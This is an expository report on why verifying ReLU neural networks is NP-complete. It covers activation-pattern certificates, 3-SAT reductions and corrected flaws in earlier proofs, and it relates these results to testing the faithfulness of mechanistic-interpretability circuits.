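# NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, and what it means for testing mechanistic hypotheses

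## Background: ReLU networks, circuits and hard problems

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A typical claim is that a handful of units, out of many thousands, produce some behaviour and that the rest hardly matter for it. Suppose a researcher tests such a claim on a thousand inputs, and each time the handful of units alone gives almost the same output as the whole network. What would it take to know that this holds on every possible input?

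More tests would help a little, but the inputs to a network are usually lists of real numbers, so there are infinitely many of them and testing can't cover them all. The alternative is a proof. Computer scientists already have programs that prove things about neural networks, which is called neural network verification. It is well known that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a standard kind of network. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and most experts doubt that there is one. Whether the researcher faces the same difficulty is less obvious, and depends on what exactly the researcher is claiming.

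### ReLU networks

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by way of many small computing units. In a ReLU network each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it is not:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function max(0, z). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains it as a switch that is off when z is negative and on otherwise. His example of a very simple network, max(0, 2x + 1), stays at 0 until x reaches −½ and then climbs with slope 2. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, write a whole layer,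 in effect, as x ↦ max(0, Wx + b), where W has one row of weights per unit and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The last layer often leaves out the maximum so that the network can output negative numbers. Training sets the weights W and biases b of each layer, and after that the network is a fixed function.

A made-up network with two units illustrates the kind of function a ReLU network computes. It has one input x, a unit A that computes max(0, x), a unit B that computes max(0, x − 1), and the output A − B.

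| Input | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | inactive | inactive | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x < 1 | active | inactive | x |
| x ≥ 1 | active | active | x − (x − 1) = 1 |

The graph is flat, then a ramp, then flat again. A function like this, made of straight pieces that meet at corners, is called piecewise linear, and here the corners are where units switch on. A ReLU network of any size is piecewise linear for the same reason. If we fix which units are on and which are off, each maximum in the formula becomes either its weighted sum or 0. The formula is then made only of nested weighted sums, so it is a linear function plus a constant.

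An activation pattern lists which units are active and which are inactive. The table above counts a unit as active when its sum is at least 0, as do Sälzer and Lange (2022) in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, since each unit has two states. Some of these patterns may never occur. In the toy network, B can't be active while A is inactive, because no number is both below 0 and at least 1. Still, the upper bound doubles with each added unit and is about 10³⁰ at 100 units.

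### The verification problem

People usually try to prove narrow properties of such a function rather than that it does its whole job. As Albarghouthi points out, nobody can define recognising a cat mathematically, so there is no theorem to prove about recognising cats in general. One property that can be defined is robustness, meaning that a small change to an input does not change the answer. Another, for a network that avoids collisions between aircraft, is that the network should turn its own plane to the right if another plane approaches from the left.

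Such properties can be described by a network, an input region (the set of inputs under consideration) and an output condition, which describes the unwanted outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether some input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. Such an input is a counterexample to the property. In Sälzer and Lange's version, the region and the condition are each a list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients that must all hold. For robustness, the region might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of a given photograph, and the condition might be that a particular wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

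If the region is 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 and the unwanted condition is "output at least 1.2", the toy network has no counterexample, because its output never exceeds 1. With a threshold of 0.9 instead, x = 0.95 is a counterexample.

With two units, one can read this off the table, but it quickly gets harder with more. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compare two small networks, each with two inputs and three ReLU units. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it might also compute the larger input, with a small error. But on (−10, −10), an input that is not in the notes, the weighted sums are all zero or negative, so all three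 units output 0 and only the final bias of 0.07 is left. The maximum is −10, so the output is off by more than 10, an error that could not be predicted from the three tests.

Papers differ on what "yes" means as an answer to the verification problem. Sälzer and Lange answer "yes" when an input of the unwanted kind exists. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, answer "no" in that case and "yes" when the network is safe. Froese and colleagues also state verification as a question about all inputs. Both conventions give the same information, but swapping "yes" and "no" can change a problem's complexity class. In this report, "yes" means that a counterexample exists.

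### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory sorts yes/no problems by how computing time grows with problem size. The class P contains the problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for a problem of size n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. "Fast" is shorthand for polynomial time, though n³ steps can be slow in practice.

For many problems nobody has found a fast method, and the standard example is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula built from variables that can be true or false. The formula consists of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Bollig gives this example:

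(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

Here the answer is yes, because setting X₂ and X₃ to true satisfies all three clauses whatever X₁ and X₄ are. Four variables have only 16 possible assignments, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good programs avoid trying them one by one, but no known program avoids exponential growth in running time on every formula.

Finding a satisfying assignment may be hard, but a program can easily check one by going through the clauses and seeing whether each contains a true literal. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that is short (polynomial in the size of the instance) and that a program can check fast. For 3-SAT, the certificate is the assignment. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve the problem fast needs no certificate. Whether P and NP are equal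 is an open question. Most experts think they are not, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer (Scientific American, *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*).

Without an answer, theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem Q to problem R is a fast translation that turns each instance of Q into an instance of R with the same answer. A fast program for R would then give a fast program for Q, which would translate each instance and run the program for R on the result. So R is at least as hard as Q. To show that a new problem is hard, one therefore translates a known hard problem into the new one, not the other way around. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and reductions can be chained, so a reduction from 3-SAT to a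 new problem is enough to show that the new problem is NP-hard. This is how Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for verifying ReLU networks.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no program is both always correct and always fast on an NP-complete problem. A program could still be fast on most of the instances people care about, and we can't infer from NP-completeness how hard any single network is to verify.

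The reverse of the 3-SAT question is whether *no* assignment satisfies the formula. For example, with three variables, there are eight clauses that use each variable once, one for every combination of negations. Each of the eight possible assignments makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the formula containing all eight clauses is unsatisfiable. Listing the assignments is enough to show this, but a formula with 300 variables has 2^300 assignments, which is too many to list. A failing assignment rules out only itself, and no one knows a kind of evidence that is short for every unsatisfiable formula.

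These reversed problems make up the class coNP, in which "no" answers have short, checkable certificates. Here a "no" means that the formula can be satisfied, and a satisfying assignment proves it. Froese and colleagues note that a problem is coNP-complete exactly when its reversal is NP-complete.

Verification also has an NP side and a coNP side. The claim that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete refers to the search for a violating input. Proving that no such input exists is the coNP side, and Bollig's notes state the results separately, NP-complete for "some input" and coNP-complete for "all inputs". A program that always finishes with the right answer solves both problems in the same time, because one can run it and flip the answer. The two results differ in the evidence that supports them. A violating input can be checked quickly, but the absence of one may have no short proof. If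 NP and coNP differ, as most theorists also expect, then in any fixed system of quickly checkable proofs, no polynomial bound on proof length covers every safe network. The researcher with the thousand tests is hoping for the second kind of result, that no input breaks the explanation.

### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

The claim "these units explain the behaviour" needs a precise definition before anyone can prove or refute it. Hadad and colleagues start from the network's computation graph, whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the connections between them. The user chooses the level of detail, so a node can be a single neuron or a larger block such as a convolution filter (a small pattern detector that the network applies across an image). A circuit is a subgraph made up of the components that someone claims produce the behaviour.

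To test such a claim, experimenters run the circuit without the rest of the network. Units in the circuit may still need inputs from outside it, so they replace the activations outside the circuit with chosen values, which is called patching. Zero-patching sets them all to 0. Mean-patching sets each component's activation to its average over a dataset. Another option is to use the same components' activations on a different input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this last option in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing an argument that zeros and means both push a model too far from activations that could really occur.

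A claim about a circuit needs to specify the patching scheme, because the choice can change whether the circuit is accepted. In the toy network, let the circuit consist of unit A alone. Zero-patching B leaves max(0, x), which is wrong by max(0, x − 1). Mean-patching B over the three inputs 0, 1 and 2 replaces its output with ⅓. For x between −1 and 2, the largest error is 1 with zero-patching and ⅔ with mean-patching, so with an error tolerance of 0.7 the circuit fails under zero-patching and passes under mean-patching.

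In practice, researchers usually find circuits by removing components and keeping those whose removal matters on a dataset. Conmy and colleagues described the common workflow in 2023 as three steps: pick a behaviour, with a dataset that brings it out and a metric for measuring it; decide on the grain of the graph; then patch again and again to strip away whatever isn't needed. One of their examples, from earlier work, is a language model that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The metric there is the probability the model gives to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gives to the others. Their own algorithm, ACDC, automates the stripping. It works backwards from the output and drops a connection if doing so moves the model's predictions, averaged over the dataset, by less than a set threshold. (The models in that work are mostly transformers,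 which contain attention layers and so are not ReLU networks in the strict sense. The complexity results for ReLU networks don't transfer to them automatically.)

An average over a dataset is a weak basis for a claim about all inputs, for two separate reasons. It can hide a large error on a rare input: with B zero-patched, 999 inputs below 1 together with the single input x = 2 give an average error of 0.001 and a worst error of 1. And it carries no information about inputs outside the dataset. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard. Write f(z) for the full network's output on input z, and f_C(z) for the circuit's output with everything else patched to fixed values. The circuit is faithful on a domain Z, within a tolerance δ, if

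‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where ‖·‖ measures the size of the difference between the two outputs. Their domains are typically small balls around chosen data points, so each contains infinitely many inputs while staying close to the data.

By this standard, the circuit made of A alone, with B set to zero, is faithful for x from −1 to 1, and a thousand tests in that range would all show an error of exactly 0. If the domain is extended to 2 and δ = 0.1, every x above 1.1 is a counterexample. So faithfulness on a domain is an "all inputs" claim, and one bad input refutes it, as in verification. Verification ordinarily concerns the output of one network, whereas faithfulness concerns the gap between two functions that share many of their weights. This shared structure may or may not make faithfulness easier to check than verification in general.

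## Why a violation can be checked quickly

Placing verification in NP requires a certificate for every "yes" answer, and the obvious choice is the counterexample itself. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver for ReLU networks and claimed that the problem is NP-complete. Its argument for membership in NP was to guess an input, run it through the network, and check that the input lies in the region and the output meets the unwanted condition. Running a network takes about one multiplication per weight, so the check looks fast.

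Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument. The time a check takes depends on the length of what the program has to read, and a list of real numbers can take infinitely many digits to write out. In the toy network that ramps from 0 to 1, with "output at least 0.9" as the unwanted condition, x = √0.9 = 0.94868… is a counterexample with infinitely many digits. Here x = 0.95 works too, but a proof has to show that such a replacement exists for every network, and that its length stays below some polynomial in the size of the instance. (The length of a fraction is the number of binary digits in its numerator and denominator, as in Bollig's notes.) Katz and colleagues gave no such bound. Sälzer and Lange point out that without one, the argument doesn't even show that an endless search would eventually find a counterexample, because no program can go through all the real numbers.

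A hypothetical network whose units can multiply their inputs together shows why the length of the violating input matters. A chain of n such units could square 2 repeatedly and reach 2^(2ⁿ). An output condition could then force the network's input to equal that number, which has 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits. For n = 30, that is over a billion digits, even though the network fits on a page. ReLU units only add numbers and multiply them by constants, so a chain of n doublings reaches only 2ⁿ, which has n + 1 digits. This makes a polynomial bound plausible, and Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the NP-completeness claim itself, but it still needed a proof.

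### The activation pattern as certificate

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired the argument by changing the certificate to an activation pattern. The pattern takes one bit per ReLU, or 300 bits for 300 ReLUs, so its length is never a problem.

To check a pattern, a program first gives every unit a variable y for its output. Write z for the unit's weighted sum, bias included, of the variables in the layer before. The equation y = max(0, z) is not linear, but each of its two cases is:

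- active: z ≥ 0 and y = z
- inactive: z ≤ 0 and y = 0

The pattern determines which case to write down for each unit. Adding the input region and the unwanted output condition, which are already lists of linear inequalities, gives a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities in real-valued variables, sometimes with a linear quantity to maximise. The program has a few lines per unit, so its size is proportional to that of the network and the two conditions, and known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

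A counterexample exists exactly when at least one pattern has a solvable linear program. If the linear program for some pattern has a solution, that solution contains an input x in the region. Running the network on x reproduces the solution's values layer by layer, because at every unit the two lines force y to equal max(0, z), so x is a counterexample. A pattern that can't occur, or that occurs only on harmless inputs, therefore has a linear program with no solution. Conversely, if a counterexample exists, running the network on it determines which units are active, and the values computed along the way satisfy the linear program for that pattern. This proves that verification is in NP.

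The two cases overlap at z = 0, but this is harmless because both give y = 0 there. Sälzer and Lange's longer 2022 version also covers other piecewise linear activation functions, including discontinuous ones, for which it matters which piece includes the boundary. The certificate then specifies the piece that each unit uses, and a strict inequality z < t becomes z ≤ t + s, where s is an extra variable that the linear program has to make negative.

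They extend the output condition similarly. If it contains an "or", the certificate also records which alternative holds. Someone testing a circuit needs this, because a circuit with a single output number violates a tolerance δ when that number is too high *or* too low.

### A worked example

Consider a made-up network with two inputs and two ReLUs,

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁),

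on the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Can f reach 3/2? Each unit can reach 1 on its own, so a quick estimate allows values up to 2. There are four patterns to go through.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | f on these inputs | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ = x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1, at (1, 0) |
| inactive | active | x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | 1, at (0, 1) |
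| inactive | inactive | x₁ = x₂ | 0 | 0 |

The largest value anywhere is 1, so the answer is no. Written out in full, the linear program for "first active, second inactive" is:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ = x₁ − x₂
- x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ = 0
- y₁ + y₂ ≥ 3/2

The first line implies that x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, but the other lines together imply that x₁ − x₂ ≥ 3/2, so there is no solution. If the threshold were 3/4 instead of 3/2, the same pattern would be a valid certificate, and solving its linear program would give a counterexample such as (3/4, 0).

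Showing that a violation exists takes only one activation pattern, but showing that none exists takes a refutation for every pattern. Each refutation is short because, by Farkas' lemma, some of the inequalities in any unsolvable linear program can be multiplied by constants and added to give a contradiction. This rules out infinitely many inputs at once. The full proof gets long because there may be very many patterns to refute.

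### How many digits a counterexample needs

In 2021 Sälzer and Lange knew of no argument for the bound on a counterexample's length that Katz and colleagues had left out, but a year later they derived it from their own proof. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. The linear program for the right activation pattern therefore yields a counterexample short enough to serve as the certificate, as in the original argument by Katz and colleagues.

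The bound on the solution is a standard textbook result in optimisation. Roughly, a solvable system has a solution at a corner, where enough of the inequalities hold with equality to determine the point. (If some variables remain free, one can set them to 0.) The coordinates of a corner solve a system of linear equations, so each is a quotient of two determinants whose number of digits grows only polynomially.

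Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) call the observation classical in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. To prove it, they start from an arbitrary real-valued counterexample and write linear inequalities for the inputs that share its activation pattern. They then add the inequalities for the region and the unwanted outputs, and pick a rational solution with few digits. In the toy network, starting from √0.9 gives 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1, so the endpoint 9/10 can replace √0.9, which has infinitely many digits.

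Their version also covers a network that runs on its own output for up to T rounds. The pattern then needs an entry for every unit in every round. If an instance gives T in binary, 30 digits can specify a billion rounds, so the certificate is no longer short. Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is then complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP in which certificates and checking time may be exponential. With no limit on the number of rounds, the problem is undecidable, which means no program answers every instance correctly. Membership in NP thus depends on the instance listing every unit the computation uses, as the description of an ordinary feedforward network does.

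### The mixed-integer encoding

Many people meet verification in another form, as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU the encoding adds a variable s and a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

- z = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- y ≤ M⁺(1 − a) and s ≤ M⁻a

If a = 0, then s is 0 and y equals z, so the unit is active. If a = 1, then y is 0 and z equals −s, so the unit is inactive. The switches therefore give the activation pattern. The constants M⁺ and M⁻ must be large enough that z stays between −M⁻ and M⁺ on the whole region. In the worked example, 1 is enough for both.

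Solving mixed-integer linear programs is in NP, so this encoding would prove the theorem if suitable constants always existed. Sälzer and Lange note that they are only guaranteed to exist if the region limits every input from both sides, which makes it possible to bound the sums in the first layer, then those in the second, and so on. Without such limits, a constant that is too small can exclude real counterexamples. For example, suppose the network is a single unit max(0, x), the region is x ≥ 0 and the unwanted condition is "output at least 1000". With M⁺ = 100 the encoding has no solution, although x = 1000 is a counterexample.

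A larger constant would clearly help here, but a proof needs a rule for choosing the constant that works for every network. The bound on digits gives such a rule, although this step is not in Sälzer and Lange's paper. If some counterexample has at most p binary digits per number, it is enough to search inputs between −2ᵖ and 2ᵖ, and this range gives the constants. But the bound on digits came from the pattern argument, so the encoding doesn't replace that argument. This difficulty does not arise for robustness queries, or for circuits tested on small balls around data points, because their inputs are already bounded.

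### Counting the patterns

The proof also gives a way to solve the problem without guessing, by trying every pattern. With k ReLUs, this takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs. A network with at most 10 ReLUs therefore needs no more than 1,024, regardless of the number of inputs or the size of the weights. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. The same count implies, though they do not state it, that verification still takes polynomial time if k grows like the logarithm of the instance size n, since 2 to the power log₂ n is n.

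Checking every pattern is infeasible for networks of practical size. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. A computer that solved a billion linear programs per second would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years to go through all 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues report that a solver that treats each ReLU as a plain either-or choice also splits exponentially in practice, and that this approach only works for very small networks. Their own solver needs far fewer splits on many queries, but this isn't guaranteed for every query.

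Checking 2ᵏ linear programs is often more than necessary, because some units may be always active or always inactive on the input region. On the region 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 3, unit A of the toy network, max(0, x), is always active. Only unit B, max(0, x − 1), is unstable, meaning that it is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others, so two linear programs are enough instead of four. In general, if only u of the k ReLUs are unstable and we know which ones, 2ᵘ linear programs are enough.

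A quick way to look for unstable units is to compute a range for each unit's sum from the ranges of its inputs, but these ranges can be too wide. Suppose the worked example had a third unit, max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 3/2). Both y₁ and y₂ range from 0 to 1, so the method gives the sum a range of −3/2 to 1/2 and the unit looks unstable. But y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 1, so the unit is always inactive. Treating a stable unit as unstable takes extra time but doesn't make the answer wrong.

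An exact method, derived here and not taken from the papers, goes through the layers in order. It finds the smallest and largest possible values of each unit's sum by solving two linear programs for every combination of states of the unstable units in earlier layers. This takes at most 2k · 2ᵘ linear programs in total. The bounded-ReLU result therefore also holds for unstable ReLUs. Verification takes polynomial time when their number is bounded, even if they are not identified in advance.

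Shrinking the region tends to make u smaller. If no unit's sum is exactly 0 at a data point, then every unit keeps its state throughout a small enough ball around that point, and solving a single linear program answers the question there. Katz and colleagues object that earlier work restricted to such regions could verify only an approximation of the desired property, since the ball may be much smaller than the region of interest.

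## How a logical formula is turned into a ReLU network

NP-completeness requires both membership in NP and NP-hardness. To show NP-hardness, Katz and colleagues set out to give a reduction from 3-SAT. Their reduction translates any 3-SAT formula into a network, an input region and an output condition, and is meant to ensure that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The translation doesn't require knowing whether such an assignment exists. It goes through the formula once and creates a few units for each clause and each variable, so it is fast even if the formula is very hard to solve.

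The output condition here is that every clause is true, whereas it ordinarily describes something unwanted, such as a wrong label. Any counterexample the verifier returns is therefore a satisfying assignment, and a proof that the network is safe also proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Logic gates made of ReLUs

Suppose for now that each input can only be 0 or 1, with 1 standing for true. Katz and colleagues build the network from three small parts, which they call gadgets:

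- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- and(y₁, …, yₘ) = y₁ + … + yₘ, where the output condition requires the sum to equal m

Only the "or" gadget needs a ReLU. If all three inputs are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If one input is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. If two or three inputs are 1, the ReLU's input falls to −1 or −2, but the ReLU still outputs 0, so the gadget still outputs 1. Each clause therefore adds at most 1 to the final sum, which reaches m only if all m clauses are true. Without this cap, a clause with three true literals would add 3 and could make up for two false clauses.

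Sälzer and Lange illustrate the construction with this formula, which is the earlier 3-SAT example with its variables numbered from 0:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The network has four inputs and computes

or(x₀, x₁, x₂) + or(1 − x₀, x₁, 1 − x₂) + or(1 − x₁, x₂, x₃),

and the output condition is that this equals 3. On the input (0, 1, 1, 0) each clause has at least one true literal, so the output is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. On (0, 0, 0, 0) the first clause is false and the output is 2.

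Some of the hidden units, such as those for "not", pass on their weighted sum z without applying a ReLU. Sälzer and Lange show that a pair of ReLUs can replace each of these units, because z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z). The reduction therefore also works for networks whose hidden units are all ReLUs.

### Inputs between 0 and 1

The input constraints in a verification problem can't limit an input to the two values 0 and 1, because they are linear inequalities. If two points satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does every point on the line segment between them, so a region that contains both 0 and 1 must also contain ½.

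The construction fails if inputs can be ½. When every variable is ½, every negation is also ½, so the three literals in each clause sum to 3/2 and every "or" gadget outputs 1. The network therefore outputs m even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

To keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues restrict each input x to the range from 0 to 1 and add two more ReLUs for it, which compute

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

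for some small number ε. The output condition requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They call it straightforward to show that this happens only if x is at most ε or at least 1 − ε.

Sälzer and Lange found that the claim is wrong. If ε is small, the input x = 2ε makes both weighted sums negative, so the gadget outputs 0 and the input passes. In fact every x from 0 to 1 passes, for any ε up to ½. With ε = 0.1, for example:

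| x | max(0, 0.1 − x) | max(0, x − 0.9) | Gadget output | Between 0 and 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |

The output is largest when x is exactly 0 or 1, so an upper limit on the output doesn't exclude any other value of x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) makes the same observation in a footnote.

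This is worse than letting in a few stray inputs. The all-halves input passes every one of these checks and still brings the final sum to m. The 2017 construction therefore turns every formula, satisfiable or not, into a network with a counterexample, and as written it says nothing about hardness. (The papers do not spell out this consequence, but it follows directly from the failure of the gadget.)

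Fortunately the gadget is easy to repair. Sälzer and Lange use

bool(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and require the output to be exactly 0. The two ReLUs together compute |x − ½|, the distance from x to ½. This distance is ½ at x = 0 and at x = 1, and nowhere else on the number line. So the gadget forces x to be an exact bit, even if the input region allows all real numbers. If every bool gadget outputs 0 and the sum of the clauses is m, then the inputs are a satisfying assignment. In the other direction, any satisfying assignment passes all the checks.

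Sälzer and Lange note that Katz and colleagues also repaired the problem, in a slightly different way, in an extended version of their paper. One can, for instance, keep the original expression and require it to be at least ε/2, which for small ε forces x to lie within ε/2 of 0 or 1. The bits are then only approximate, so a false clause can contribute as much as 3ε/2 to the sum, while a true clause may contribute only 1 − ε/2. The sum can distinguish all m clauses being true from one being false only if ε is smaller than 2/(m + 3), so ε must shrink as the formula grows.

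A third repair, in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, needs only one ReLU per variable because it requires x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0. This expression rises from 0 to ½ as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange describe another proof that goes wrong by treating real numbers as bits, a 2018 hardness proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska that relies on the signs of numbers. Suppose −3 and −1 both stand for "false" because they have the same sign. Adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have different signs, so two versions of "false" can lead to different results later in the network.

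The repaired reduction can also be used to test verifiers, because it produces networks for which the right answer is known. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes a benchmark of 96 such networks, made from formulas with 5 to 144 variables and one to six clauses per variable. Each satisfiable formula is made by choosing an assignment and then adding random clauses that don't contradict it. Each unsatisfiable formula starts as "X₁ and not X₁" and grows by repeatedly replacing a clause C with the two clauses "C or Xₖ" and "C or not Xₖ". Any assignment that satisfies both new clauses also satisfies C, so the formula stays unsatisfiable. Half of the 96 networks have a counterexample.

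### A network with one hidden layer

The network described so far has several layers, and it has a separate output for each bool gadget. Sälzer and Lange go on to compress it into a single hidden layer with a single output. The input region is the box [0,1]ⁿ, meaning that each of the n inputs lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

y(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ(x)).

Here sⱼ(x) is the sum of the values of the three literals in clause j, where the literal Xᵢ has the value xᵢ and "not Xᵢ" has the value 1 − xᵢ. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs and each clause takes one, so the network has 2n + m hidden units for n variables and m clauses. The output condition is y = n/2.

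The absolute values act as rewards for being close to a bit, and the other terms act as penalties for false clauses. On the box, each reward is at most ½, reaching ½ only if xᵢ is 0 or 1, and no penalty is negative. So y is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every reward is ½ and every penalty is 0. In that case x is a corner of the box, that is, a list of bits. At a corner, sⱼ counts the true literals in clause j, so the penalty is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Hence all the clauses are true at x. Conversely, at the corner given by a satisfying assignment, every reward is ½ and every penalty is 0, so y equals n/2. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when y equals n/2 somewhere on the box, which is equivalent to "y is at least n/2" because y never exceeds n/2 there.

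This version needs the box, unlike the bool gadget, because a reward can be larger than ½ outside the box. For example, an input of 2 would give a reward of 3/2, and the extra 1 could offset the penalty for a false clause.

For the example formula, with its four variables and three clauses, the network has 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 hidden units. After simplifying the penalties, the output is

y = |x₀ − ½| + |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½|
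 − max(0, 1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂)
 − max(0, x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1)
 − max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

and a counterexample is an input on which y = 4/2 = 2.

| Input | Sum of rewards | Penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1.8 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Of the 16 corners, ten satisfy the formula and give an output of 2. The other six each make one clause false and give an output of 1. The all-halves input, which was a counterexample to the original construction, still has no penalties, but now it has no rewards either.

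In this network, finding an activation pattern amounts to finding an assignment. For each variable, one of the two reward units is active when xᵢ is above ½ and the other when it is below, so the states of these units record how to round x to bits. All 2n of them are unstable on the box. The clause units add little to the difficulty. Once we know on which side of ½ each input lies, the rewards are linear, and a single linear program can maximise y, with one extra variable for each penalty. So 2ⁿ linear programs are enough, instead of one for each of the 2 to the power 2n + m patterns. (This count is derived here and does not come from the papers.)

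*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reduction that feeds the network a single number instead of one input per variable. The number's base-4 digits store the whole assignment, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. The output is a sum with one term per clause. Among inputs with only these digits, it is 0 exactly when all the clauses are true.

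### The gap below n/2

If the formula is unsatisfiable, y stays below n/2 on the whole box. The argument above does not say how far below. If the best input could come within a millionth of n/2, the reduction would be valid but fragile, because the answer would depend on tiny differences in the output. This doesn't happen:

If no assignment satisfies the formula and each clause contains three different variables, then y(x) ≤ n/2 − 1 for every x in the box.

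This bound and its proof were derived for this report, not taken from Sälzer and Lange. However, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses the same kind of rounding on a closely related network.

To prove it, take any x in the box and let a be the corner obtained by rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going to 1. Let dᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to aᵢ. Since xᵢ is dᵢ away from the nearer end of the interval, its reward is ½ − dᵢ, and the rewards add up to n/2 − Σdᵢ.

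No assignment satisfies the formula, so at least one clause is false at a. Let its variables be Xₚ, X_q and Xᵣ. At a, all three of its literals are 0. At x, each of them has risen by exactly the distance its variable has moved. (If the literal is Xₚ, then aₚ = 0 and the literal's value is xₚ = dₚ. If it is "not Xₚ", then aₚ = 1 and the value is 1 − xₚ = dₚ.) The penalty for this clause is therefore at least 1 − (dₚ + d_q + dᵣ), and no other penalty is negative. Putting the two parts together,

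y(x) ≤ n/2 − Σdᵢ − 1 + (dₚ + d_q + dᵣ) ≤ n/2 − 1.

The last step holds because the three variables are different, so dₚ, d_q and dᵣ are three separate terms of Σdᵢ.

Moving away from a corner can reduce the penalty for a false clause, but it reduces the rewards by at least as much. The table above shows an example, although its formula is satisfiable. Moving from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0, 0, 0) lowers the first penalty from 1 to 0.8 and the rewards from 2 to 1.8, so y stays at 1.

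The smallest example with an unsatisfiable formula uses all eight clauses on three variables. Its network has 2 × 3 + 8 = 14 hidden units, and the question is whether y can reach 3/2. Each of the eight corners makes exactly one clause false, so each gives 3/2 − 1 = ½, and no input gives more. This maximum equals n/2 − 1, so the bound can't be improved in general. The all-halves input gives 0, but some other points inside the box also reach ½. At (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), for example, each reward is only ⅙, but all the penalties are 0.

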